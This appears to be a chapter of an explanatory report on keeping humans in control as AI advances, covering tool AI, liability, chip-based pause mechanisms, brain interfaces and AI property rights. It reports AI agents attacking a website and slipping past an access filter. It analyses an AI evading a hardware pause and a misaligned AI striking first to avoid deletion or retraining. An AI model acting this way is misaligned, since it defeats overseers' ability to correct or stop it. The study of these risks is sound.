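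Cowen suggested that "checks and balances forever" was a more likely outcome than AIs joining forces against people. Mowshowitz replied that gradual disempowerment does not require AIs to join forces. He argued that monkeys survive because many people want them to, not because of checks and balances among humans. Checks and balances among AIs might likewise do little to protect people.

Some commenters on his post thought "corrigible" AI would prevent this. They used the word for an AI that is obedient in the sense that it works as an extension of its user and has no separate goals. One compared having such an AI to getting prosthetic legs, and having an independent AI to being carried by someone else. The commenter admitted that corrigibility was still a concept and far from a technical plan.

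Even if an AI pursues whatever goals people give it, a company may do better by letting the AI choose the goals. If the AI is corrigible, the managers could take back control whenever they wished, but doing so could still put them out of business.

Another commenter pointed out that *Gradual Disempowerment* seemed to disagree that loyal AI would be enough. A co-author confirmed this, saying that even fully aligned representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor", but added, "I'm not certain about this." The co-author thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

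The researcher gave the example of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AGI as its diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that humans had missed. Or the more sophisticated ones might race to make binding threats, while the weaker ones might refuse any complicated deal because it might eventually leave them powerless.

In a second example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely act for them. But these humans make less money than those who work for themselves, and slowly lose influence. The city keeps taxing the forest or bidding for it. In the end, even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

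The analogy leaves out an important advantage. People still own the companies and elect the governments that are adopting AI, whereas the monkeys never owned the city or wrote its laws. The analogy fits better if representatives arrive only after people have lost most of what they could have defended.

Kulveit, who also worked on the paper, has another reason for doubt. He says people can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company also relies on human brains and loses information as it passes between employees. AI would remove these limits, and Kulveit would bet that it is easier to "upload Google, than to upload you". A company's AIs could share everything and pursue one plan, while millions of personal AIs would each pursue a different person's wishes.

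One reader replied that personal AIs could also coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another asked why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. If every shareholder had a loyal AI adviser, the advisers should notice the danger and tell their users to vote against it. This would work best for a danger that threatened all shareholders equally. If automation made the largest shareholders richer and left everyone else powerless, their advisers might loyally tell them to vote for it.

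Equally clever advisers also wouldn't necessarily keep people's shares of wealth equal. A commenter on Kulveit's post noted that large fortunes can earn higher returns than small ones because some investments require a large initial sum. If a small saver earned 4% a year and a large investor earned 6%, the saver's wealth relative to the investor's would fall by about 61% in 50 years, even with perfect advice.

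Timing is also a problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that while AI is still limited, an assistant will not help an ordinary person much against full-time teams of lawyers and officials. The commenter added that by the time the assistant is good enough for its user's own skill not to matter, AI will have taken her job, leaving her little to bargain with. This argument overgeneralises, because AI will not replace everyone at the same time. A nurse might have an excellent AI legal adviser for years before a robot can do her work, and she could use it to win lasting rights, though a translator might not have that time.

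Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help "on the margin", and prefers them to leaving capable AI to companies and states. He concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. A commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI that follows that citizen's values, and that all of these AIs debate in a parliament under fixed rules. Wealth would no longer buy a smarter representative. But the government would run the computers, so citizens would need a way to stop it from changing the rules.

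## Narrowing the gap: tool AI, hardware limits and brain interfaces

A personal AI can help its user bargain, but it does not stop AI systems from advancing further beyond her understanding. Some proposals try to keep that gap narrow, either by limiting AI through its design or the chips it runs on, or by raising human ability until people can keep up.

### Tools and agents

Tool AI acts on a person's instructions step by step and does not pursue goals on its own. A programmer using it asks for one piece of code, reads it and asks for the next. With an autonomous agent, the programmer can ask for a finished app and come back hours later, leaving the agent to choose which files to change, which outside services to use and what to do when something fails.

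The practical case for tool AI weakens as AI improves. Having a person check each step stops errors from building up, which matters when the AI is unreliable. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, so its user has good reason to keep checking. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 98%, and paying someone to check becomes harder to justify.

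Buterin's example in 2023 was drawing software. Most image generators took one instruction and did the rest, but he wanted something closer to Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He thought this would also be safer, because people who give feedback at every stage have less reason to leave the planning to a machine. And it would give AI developers something to build, when the safety movement was mainly telling them to stop.

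Larger jobs need a different arrangement, since nobody can approve every step in building a factory. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* starts from how organisations divide such work among planners, decision-makers, project managers and auditors. Drexler argues against merging these roles into "a single opaque process". AI systems could fill many of the roles, while people choose between competing plans and read reports from auditors who took no part in the work.

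David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a more ambitious version in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates modelling the world, planning and acting. Suppose a coastal city wants protection from floods:

1. AI systems help scientists build a mathematical model of the coast that people can understand.
2. Other systems help residents express what they want, and what they refuse to risk, in the model's terms.
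3. A planner proposes a barrier, and a simulator searches for ways it could fail, such as a storm that traps river water behind it.
4. A bargaining program selects a plan that nobody can improve for one district without making it worse for another.
5. The districts' representatives decide whether to accept the plan, and only then does any AI act on it.

Davidad wanted to solve a much bigger problem than floods, with a system that could end the period of greatest danger from AI. This would require a model of much of the world that people could understand and that was accurate enough to rely on. They would also need a list of measurable harms, chosen so that catastrophe would be unlikely as long as all of them stayed near zero. He thought all this was plausible, and that if any part proved impossible, people would find out before deployment, making the project "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

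A commenter doubted that people could judge such formal descriptions, because they struggle with even a few hundred lines. Davidad replied that Google has several billion lines of code, and that at least three people have reviewed each line. But Google can correct a bad line the next day, whereas Davidad's system might follow its approved plan for decades and build planetary-scale infrastructure. People would make one very large decision and then live with the result, which is closer to a pivotal act than to an artist working with Photoshop. In March 2024 he called the draft largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, his research programme at ARIA.

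### Keeping AI a tool

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to allow only AI that serves as a tool. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By contrast, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is highly capable but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and an auction bot acts autonomously but can do little else.

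Aguirre would allow powerful tools if people kept "meaningful human control". People would make the key decisions, and wherever a system acted by itself, its developers would have to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate. He hopes that mathematical proof could eventually guarantee some properties, such as a working off switch.

Aguirre's *Appendixes* turn this into proposed rules. FLOP, or floating-point operations, measure how much calculation a computer has done.

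| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one of them | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on its use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
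| Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Ban | Ban |

In 2025 Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a general system without strong autonomy or expert-level intelligence. His test for strong autonomy is whether a system can carry out long, consequential tasks without much supervision. METR's time-horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview suggests that leading models now pass this test, at least in software. A law like this would therefore have to restrict products that companies already sell, which is politically harder than forbidding something nobody has built.

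Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. He still thinks waiting is better, because people can build AGI later if they learn how to make it safe, and almost everyone would then benefit. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime, which is a serious loss if the delay is long. The size of that loss depends on how much AI tools can do, and Aguirre expects them to speed up medical research considerably.

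His answer to whether people could manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He expects many workers to lose their jobs over a period of years even without AGI, and companies to use AI to hold people's attention and manipulate them. His proposal would slow gradual disempowerment more than prevent it.

Aguirre also disagrees with Buterin about open models. He points out that users can usually remove the safety measures from downloaded models, so he wants strong restrictions on which models developers may publish. This would keep some dangerous tools away from criminals, but it would leave more people dependent on companies for their AI.

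### The cost of waiting for a person

Organisations that remove humans from a process can work faster than those that keep them. Suppose a design job takes ten hours, including one hour for a manager to review it. If AI does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours. A rival whose AI also does the review finishes in 0.1 hours, about eleven times faster. Even a much faster AI would hardly help the first firm, because the manager's review would still take an hour.

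She could review only one job in ten, which would cut the average to about 0.2 hours, but nobody would read the other nine. How much an extra hour matters depends on the work. A customer who has waited three weeks for a kitchen will not notice it, but an officer trying to stop a missile does not have an hour to spare.

The firm might accept the delay if the manager improved the work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by combining the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

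Human–AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two of the experiments show how this can happen. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

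Most of those experiments used AI from before the chatbot era. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 comparisons included AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain than the total number of comparisons suggests. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

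Human–AI teams may be able to do better than these results. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when people and AI took different parts of a task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI instead gave advice and a person made the final decision. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind that review and found tentative evidence that teams did better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI seemed to improve results when people also got this feedback, and to worsen them when they did not.

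*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is also more encouraging. It reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, and most reported benefits from human–AI teams. But the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task, and seldom patient outcomes.

Giving a person the final say may still be worthwhile even when it reduces accuracy. A human judge, for example, might make an AI's rulings slightly less accurate on average but refuse to convict a political opponent. The experiments did not measure that protection, and a firm earns nothing by providing it. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, firms will therefore have less commercial reason to keep people in charge, and any society that wants to keep them in charge will have to change the incentives.

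### Making somebody pay

Legal liability is one way to do this. People and companies can be sued for damage they cause, which makes risky products more expensive to use. Suppose an autonomous agent earns a firm £1 million a year more than a tool, but has an extra 1% chance each year of causing £200 million of damage. If the firm must pay for the damage, the extra risk costs it an average of £2 million a year, so the tool is more profitable.

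In *d/acc*, Buterin prefers to start by placing legal liability on the users of AI, because they decide how to use it. Fear of a lawsuit would push them towards what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", after the wearable robots of science fiction, and away from systems that act independently. Starting with users would also put less pressure on developers to keep their models closed or check every customer's identity.

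Many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. If the firm in the example were worth only £50 million, it would go bankrupt after an accident and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. The firm's own accident costs would average £0.5 million a year, so it would choose the agent. Compulsory insurance could correct this, since an insurer would charge about £2 million a year to cover the full risk.

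Buterin would also hold responsible the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. Critics say this would not work for open models, whose developers cannot control what people do with them. Buterin thinks the problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. His more unusual idea is to make people liable when an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Even a laboratory that never used AI would then have a strong reason to secure a machine that makes DNA.

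*How to not build AGI* proposes strict liability for anyone who builds or runs AI with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which Aguirre considers the most dangerous kind. They would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and victims could recover full damages from any of the companies responsible. In the worst cases, executives could face criminal charges. A judge could also order a company to stop. Developers would face only ordinary liability, which usually depends on fault, if they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

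This would make a tool more attractive than an agent for many businesses, but neither man thinks liability is enough. Buterin notes that it does not cover armed forces, and Aguirre considers it a quick first step before regulation. Liability also works only if courts survive the harm, so a developer who expects an AI takeover to end the legal system has no reason to fear a lawsuit over it. And it offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because a firm that lawfully replaces its staff has usually done nothing the staff can sue over.

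### A pause button for industrial chips

If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support limits on hardware. He had seen how quickly rules about particular models could become outdated. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported a very strong model with a training cost of about $6 million.

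His design applies to industrial AI chips, not laptops. Each chip would contain a small secure component that let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's. Random inspections would check that manufacturers had complied.

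Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop the chips by refusing to sign. This is considerable protection against an AI that wanted to keep running during a pause, because it would have to hack or persuade all three. But an attacker who wanted to shut down the world's data centres would need to disable only one. Stopping the chips would also become more disruptive over time, and a society that relied on AI to run its hospitals and power stations might be unable to do it at all.

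The button would take years to install. If the amount of AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the component, chips with it will provide 90% of that power after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Governments could move faster by updating existing chips. Aguirre says many of those chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of his own scheme.

Buterin wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation with wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The length of the delay depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with the remaining chips.

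Suppose the cut divides computing power by R, hardware then stays fixed, and better algorithms multiply what each chip can do by g every year. After t years, the remaining chips can do gᵗ/R times as much as all the chips could before the cut. They regain the old level when gᵗ = R, which gives:

t = ln R / ln g.

| Cut in computing power | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
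|---|---|---|
| 90% (R = 10) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% (R = 100) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

In the earlier example, defenders needed 18 months to equip buildings, computers and borders. Three of the four cases in the table give them at least that long. The fourth, a 90% cut with sixfold progress, gives them about 15 months, so they would finish too late. The sixfold column also applies to a leaky pause, in which algorithms improve threefold and the number of working chips outside the scheme doubles each year.

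The pause could last longer than the table suggests, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If the shortage slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, making up for a 90% cut would take 5.7 years. However, the cut would reduce how many copies of existing models can run, not how capable each copy is. A company with computing power for 700 agents would have enough for 70.

Who holds the remaining tenth also matters. If it were scattered among millions of consumer machines, it would be difficult to combine. But if an army had secretly kept its chips out of the scheme, a pause would stop its rivals and leave it with the most powerful AI. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures make official exemptions hard to arrange, but they cannot reveal a hidden data centre.

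The end of the pause would be dangerous too. After two years of threefold progress a year, switching every chip back on would give the world nine times the effective computing power it had before the pause, or 36 times if progress were sixfold a year. The bodies could at first give their signatures only in some weeks. This would reduce the chips' running time, but they would still run at full power. Any defences people had built would face this jump almost immediately.

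Aguirre's scheme is permanent and more flexible. He would limit the computing that goes into any model and the speed at which it runs, and have an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee the limits. Chips could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, and stop after a certain amount of work until a "governor" renewed their licence. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP a second would need regular permission. A cluster at that threshold would take about 32 years to reach his training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so ordinary computing centres could operate under the rules without making it easy to train a banned model.

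That flexibility creates a political risk, because authorities who can license one cluster at a time can favour their friends. Buterin's design gives them fewer choices and therefore fewer opportunities for abuse.

Both schemes weaken with time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, regulators would have to cut Aguirre's limit to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP within five years to hold capability steady, which is below the level at which he would require companies to report their training. Aguirre acknowledges that better hardware would bring smaller and smaller machines under the rules. Buterin expects a laptop to match a given supercomputer's abilities about five years later.

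### Sabotage and voluntary pauses

Countries that cannot agree on a pause might still hold one another back with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would hold back from building AI that would let it dominate the others, because it would know that its rivals could sabotage the project. They could begin with espionage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

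This requires no treaty or trust, but rivals must notice in time. That would be harder if the decisive advance came from a better algorithm rather than a huge new building. A mistaken alarm could also start a war. The strategy also conflicts with d/acc, because secure software and resilient power supplies would protect a data centre from sabotage as well as they protect a hospital. Missiles would then be the main remaining threat.

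AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026 without any threat from another country. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

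OpenAI went further in September, after an agent slipped past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. The company paused other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could use external tools, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

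These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. But the restraint was brief compared with the years Buterin wants, and it followed failures that alarmed the companies themselves. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 4.2 months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks misses an increase of about 8% in that length. A company has much less reason to pause a profitable model that does exactly what its customers ask, even if those customers are using it to replace their staff.

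Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

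### Connecting people to machines

Buterin expects someone to build superintelligence eventually, so he also wants to make people more capable. In 2023 he argued that no group of people using tools with their hands could keep up with an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person.

His path begins with today's AI tools. Virtual reality and myoelectric devices, which read the electrical activity of muscles, would let people direct AI more quickly. Brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, might reduce the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow. Finally, people might upload their minds to run on computers.

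Brain interfaces are at an early stage. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford used implanted electrodes to turn a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, although the system got about one word in four wrong. The following year, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported up to 97.5% accuracy for a man with motor neurone disease, at about 32 words a minute. The implants restored part of an ability lost to illness, but they were still much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words a minute.

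A better brain implant might not let people communicate much faster than a fast typist. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries roughly one bit because a reader can often guess what comes next, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in memory contests and video games, while the senses take in around a billion bits a second.

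They conclude that the main obstacle is slow thought rather than slow typing or speech. If so, someone with an implant would still direct a computer at about 10 bits a second. Shortening the delay would make the computer feel more like part of her body but would not let her make many more decisions.

People can sometimes exert control with only a few bits. Choosing one of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits, about a second's worth of human behaviour, and a president can order a retreat with a single word. Checking is harder, because if an AI produces 10,000 bits of decisions a second, a supervisor who can handle 10 must take 99.9% of them on trust. She must also trust whoever drew up the 1,024 plans, since the best one may not be on the list.

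Uploading might remove the limit. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would handle 10,000 bits a second by the same measure. Nobody knows how to copy a human mind, or whether the copy would be the same person. Even if uploading were possible, uploads might not keep much economic power. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people could copy uploaded workers so cheaply that competition would push wages down towards the cost of running them.

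### Would a merged being still be in charge?

Whether merger preserves human power depends on what happens when the person and the machine disagree. If she can overrule the machine, disconnect it and still approve of what she did with it, the machine has extended her abilities. If she can only watch it act, her body has become part of an AI system. Her approval may not be good evidence that she is in control, because an interface that can write to her brain as well as read from it might change what she approves of. Buterin acknowledges the danger of giving technology that kind of access to people's minds, and wants a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead. But the leading brain-interface projects, like those in most of the fields he recommends, were still proprietary in January 2025.

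Competition could also favour merged beings that let their machine half make the decisions. The experiments on human–AI teams suggest that a person's judgement stops improving the result once the AI alone performs better than the person. A closer connection might change that, because poor communication could explain some of the losses. If it did not, a merged lawyer who deferred to her implant would win more cases than one who overrode it, and would attract more clients as a result.

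Buterin admits that some of these steps are irreversible and may give powerful people a further advantage. He replies that AI has already divided people into those who can use it and those who cannot, and that independent superintelligence would make the problem worse. He may be right, but this does little for people who do not want an implant. They would have to compete for work with people who had merged with AI as well as with machines, so they would need some source of power that did not depend on keeping up with either.

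## Ownership, voting and legal rights

Property and votes give people power that does not depend on working as well as machines. A shareholder collects the same dividend whether or not she could run the company, and a pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. If people held enough of both, they might keep control of their societies even after machines surpassed them at every kind of work. But shares and votes work only while courts, officials and companies respect them, and by then these may no longer need anything from shareholders and voters.

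### Spreading ownership

In the earlier example of an economy filling up with AI, workers' share of income fell to 1%, and the rest went to the AI's owners. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, warns that this would also make those who already hold power harder to dislodge. One remedy is to make everyone an owner before the change is complete.

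Governments have given citizens small amounts of capital for reasons unrelated to AI. Under a 2025 law, the United States puts $1,000 into a stock-market fund for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. A person would need far more to live on capital. An income of $30,000 a year at a 4% return requires $750,000, and giving every American that much would take about $255 trillion, more than all American households now own. Either the AI economy would have to grow a great deal first, or the government would have to take a large part of existing fortunes, whose owners would fight it.

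A public fund can hold shares on everyone's behalf. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Both governments started with a resource they controlled. A legislature that wanted a similar fund for AI would have to buy its stake, or demand shares from AI companies in return for something they need, such as land or a grid connection. Later governments would also have to keep the scheme going. Britain opened an investment account for every child born from September 2002, then ended the scheme for new babies in 2011 to save money.

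Taxes on AI income could raise money sooner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest making them progressive and using the revenue to pay people and subsidise human work in important sectors. AI income is hard to define when every firm uses AI, and data centres may move abroad if a country taxes it heavily. South Korea took a small step towards such taxes in 2017, when it announced a cut to a tax break for firms that invest in automation.

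An official can stop a public benefit more easily than a dividend from privately held shares, but private holdings tend to become concentrated in fewer hands. Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Piketty found that Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2% a year above inflation on their endowments from 1980 to 2010, while American universities with endowments under $100 million earned 6.2%.

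Trammell points out that concentrated ownership of capital makes incomes unequal only if capital produces a large share of all income. Work still produces more income than capital. If AI reversed that, differences in investment returns would largely decide how much of the economy each family controlled.

### Could owners lose control anyway?

Even if people owned everything at the start of the transition, they might not keep it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) develops the comparison with the aristocracy that Duvenaud also uses. He adds that the huge investments needed for railways and factories ought to have favoured the landowners, yet in many countries the landowners lost their position, and did so peacefully.

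Millidge thinks today's owners could lose their economic position because growth would come from things they do not yet own. AI systems and computing power may overtake today's companies and houses as sources of wealth, just as factories overtook farmland. An investor cannot buy a share of everything, since index funds hold established companies while most of the growth happens in new ones, some of which need little outside money. Investors also cannot tell in advance how valuable a new business will be, so they cannot charge it the full worth of their capital, and some of the gains stay with whoever runs it. If AI agents run the business, they can build up capital of their own.

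The original owners of capital and their heirs can gradually lose most of their share of wealth even if they capture nearly all of the return on their capital. If each round of growth dwarfs the one before and they capture 99% of the return, they own half of everything after 69 rounds. If they capture 80%, they own 11% after ten rounds. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value today. He thinks people will probably grow richer as their share shrinks over decades or even centuries, and he expects their political power to outlast their economic power.

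On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest. Some aristocrats became industrialists and made a lot of money. That helps explain why aristocrats gave up their power, but it is not very reassuring, because humanity is no better at acting together.

A more important weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost ground to other people. If the law does not let AI systems own anything, any wealth that one investor fails to capture must go to another person, company or government. Millidge's arithmetic would then describe growing inequality among people rather than a transfer of wealth to machines.

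His argument about control is harder to answer because it does not depend on who holds the shares. Shareholders already struggle to direct managers, who know and care more about the company than someone with a small stake in each of 500 firms. AI managers could be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another, so people might have little control over companies even if they owned every share.

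### What enforces a property right?

A property right is a claim that other people will back up. If a stranger moves into a woman's house, she can call the police, a judge can check the land registry, and officers can remove him. The police also protect the homes of many owners who contribute nothing to the economy, such as infants with trust funds. One reason is that the same rules protect productive people, so a government that robbed infants would frighten investors too. AI-run companies would also rely on these rules, and might leave human owners alone to avoid weakening them.

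This protection fails if a government can single out one group. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover loans from anyone in its prisons, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. The damage to the economy did not stop the Inquisition, because the king and nobles could do little to restrain the Church.

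A hostile government could also use taxes to force people to sell, and AI systems could bring this about if they could vote or controlled the people who did. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI so capable still being subject to human control and the property laws of 2025. The essay argues from this that a few capital owners will not rule over a starving majority, because people would force redistribution along the way unless the change came overnight. An ordinary family's savings depend on the same property laws, so they may not be safe either.

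### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

People would have more influence over institutions if their work were still worth paying for. Comparative advantage, which economists cite as a reason to expect that some work will remain for people, suggests that it would be. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. If she did her own tax return in half an hour, she would lose $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice hires her and both gain.

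The example works because there is only one Alice and her time is limited. A firm that needs more AI can run another copy, and it will pay a person at most what the copy would cost:

wage ceiling = price of an hour of AI ÷ hours of human work the AI does in that hour.

If AI costs $1 an hour and does an hour of human work in six minutes, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $0.10 an hour for the same work. Because of comparative advantage, some trade can still benefit both sides, but the person's pay may be too low to buy food. After tractors arrived, American horses could still pull ploughs, but their work often no longer covered the cost of keeping them. The number of horses and mules fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

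Scarce computing power would raise the ceiling. If firms want to run more AI than the world's chips allow, they bid up the price until an hour of AI costs as much as it can earn in its best available use.

| Situation | Price of an hour of AI | Human hours of work done in that hour | Wage ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are plentiful | $1 | 10 | $0.10 |
| Chips are scarce | $100 | 10 | $10 |
| Chips are scarce, and AI gets ten times faster at this job only | $100 | 100 | $1 |
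| Chips are scarce, and AI gets ten times faster at everything, so an hour of it earns ten times as much | $1,000 | 100 | $10 |

People could therefore earn good wages as long as there were too few chips for AI to do all the work that was much more valuable than theirs. High chip prices would encourage manufacturers to make more, which would lower the ceiling on wages again. The hardware limits that Buterin and Aguirre discuss for safety would also hold wages up.

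Trade could also fail if AI ran short of something people need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that keeping people alive might then cost AI systems more than human work was worth. But they argue that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, and would then run short of computing power instead, which people can live without.

The ceiling does not apply where customers insist on a person, as they may with a priest or a violinist. Robots may also remain worse than people at some delicate manual work for a long time. These jobs could support many people, but only if their customers also had incomes.

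### Letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want to use trade to keep the peace with AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law, a company that finds that its AI is misaligned can delete or retrain it, and the courts and police will take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike even earlier. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with the payoff to people first in each pair.

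| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Like the two rival countries that hand control to AI, both sides end up worse off, with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. A contract not to fight would not help, because the winner could destroy the court meant to enforce it. A legal ban on shutting AI systems down would not be credible either, since people would be tempted to repeal it whenever they stood to gain.

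Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce a deal of this size, and both sides would gain from it. In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000, the most that an attack could bring. AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them from crime. The law could withdraw their rights if they used their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

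The figure of 1,667 leaves out the chance that trade will end. If each round has the same small chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one round a day, the chance of trade ending within a year would have to be below about 20%. More frequent trades would make this condition easier to meet, but it might still fail if an AI was rapidly outgrowing its need for people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace holds in their model only if the game has no fixed last round, because if both sides knew when the game would end, each would want to attack just before the other.

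Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other to keep the peace. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000 to each, a side would do better to keep the peace only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. If it were worth 10,000, a 17% chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would build this trust, because it would show that people intended to trade.

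Evidence from India and Israel suggests that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade. But the people in these cases remained useful to one another. If AI could do an hour of human work for $0.10, wages could not rise above that, and replacing five billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year would cost $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of what the world now produces. The prospect of losing so little would not do much to deter conflict.

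The cost of war could be a stronger reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. But the bargain gets worse for people as AI gets stronger. If AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from fighting and people could expect 4%. AI would then accept any settlement that left people with less than 24%.

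Peace on those terms would be a severe case of relative disempowerment. Property rights could also speed up the loss of influence that Millidge describes, by letting wealth pass from people to machines. He wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Kulveit and colleagues also list restrictions on ownership and market participation by AIs as possible remedies.

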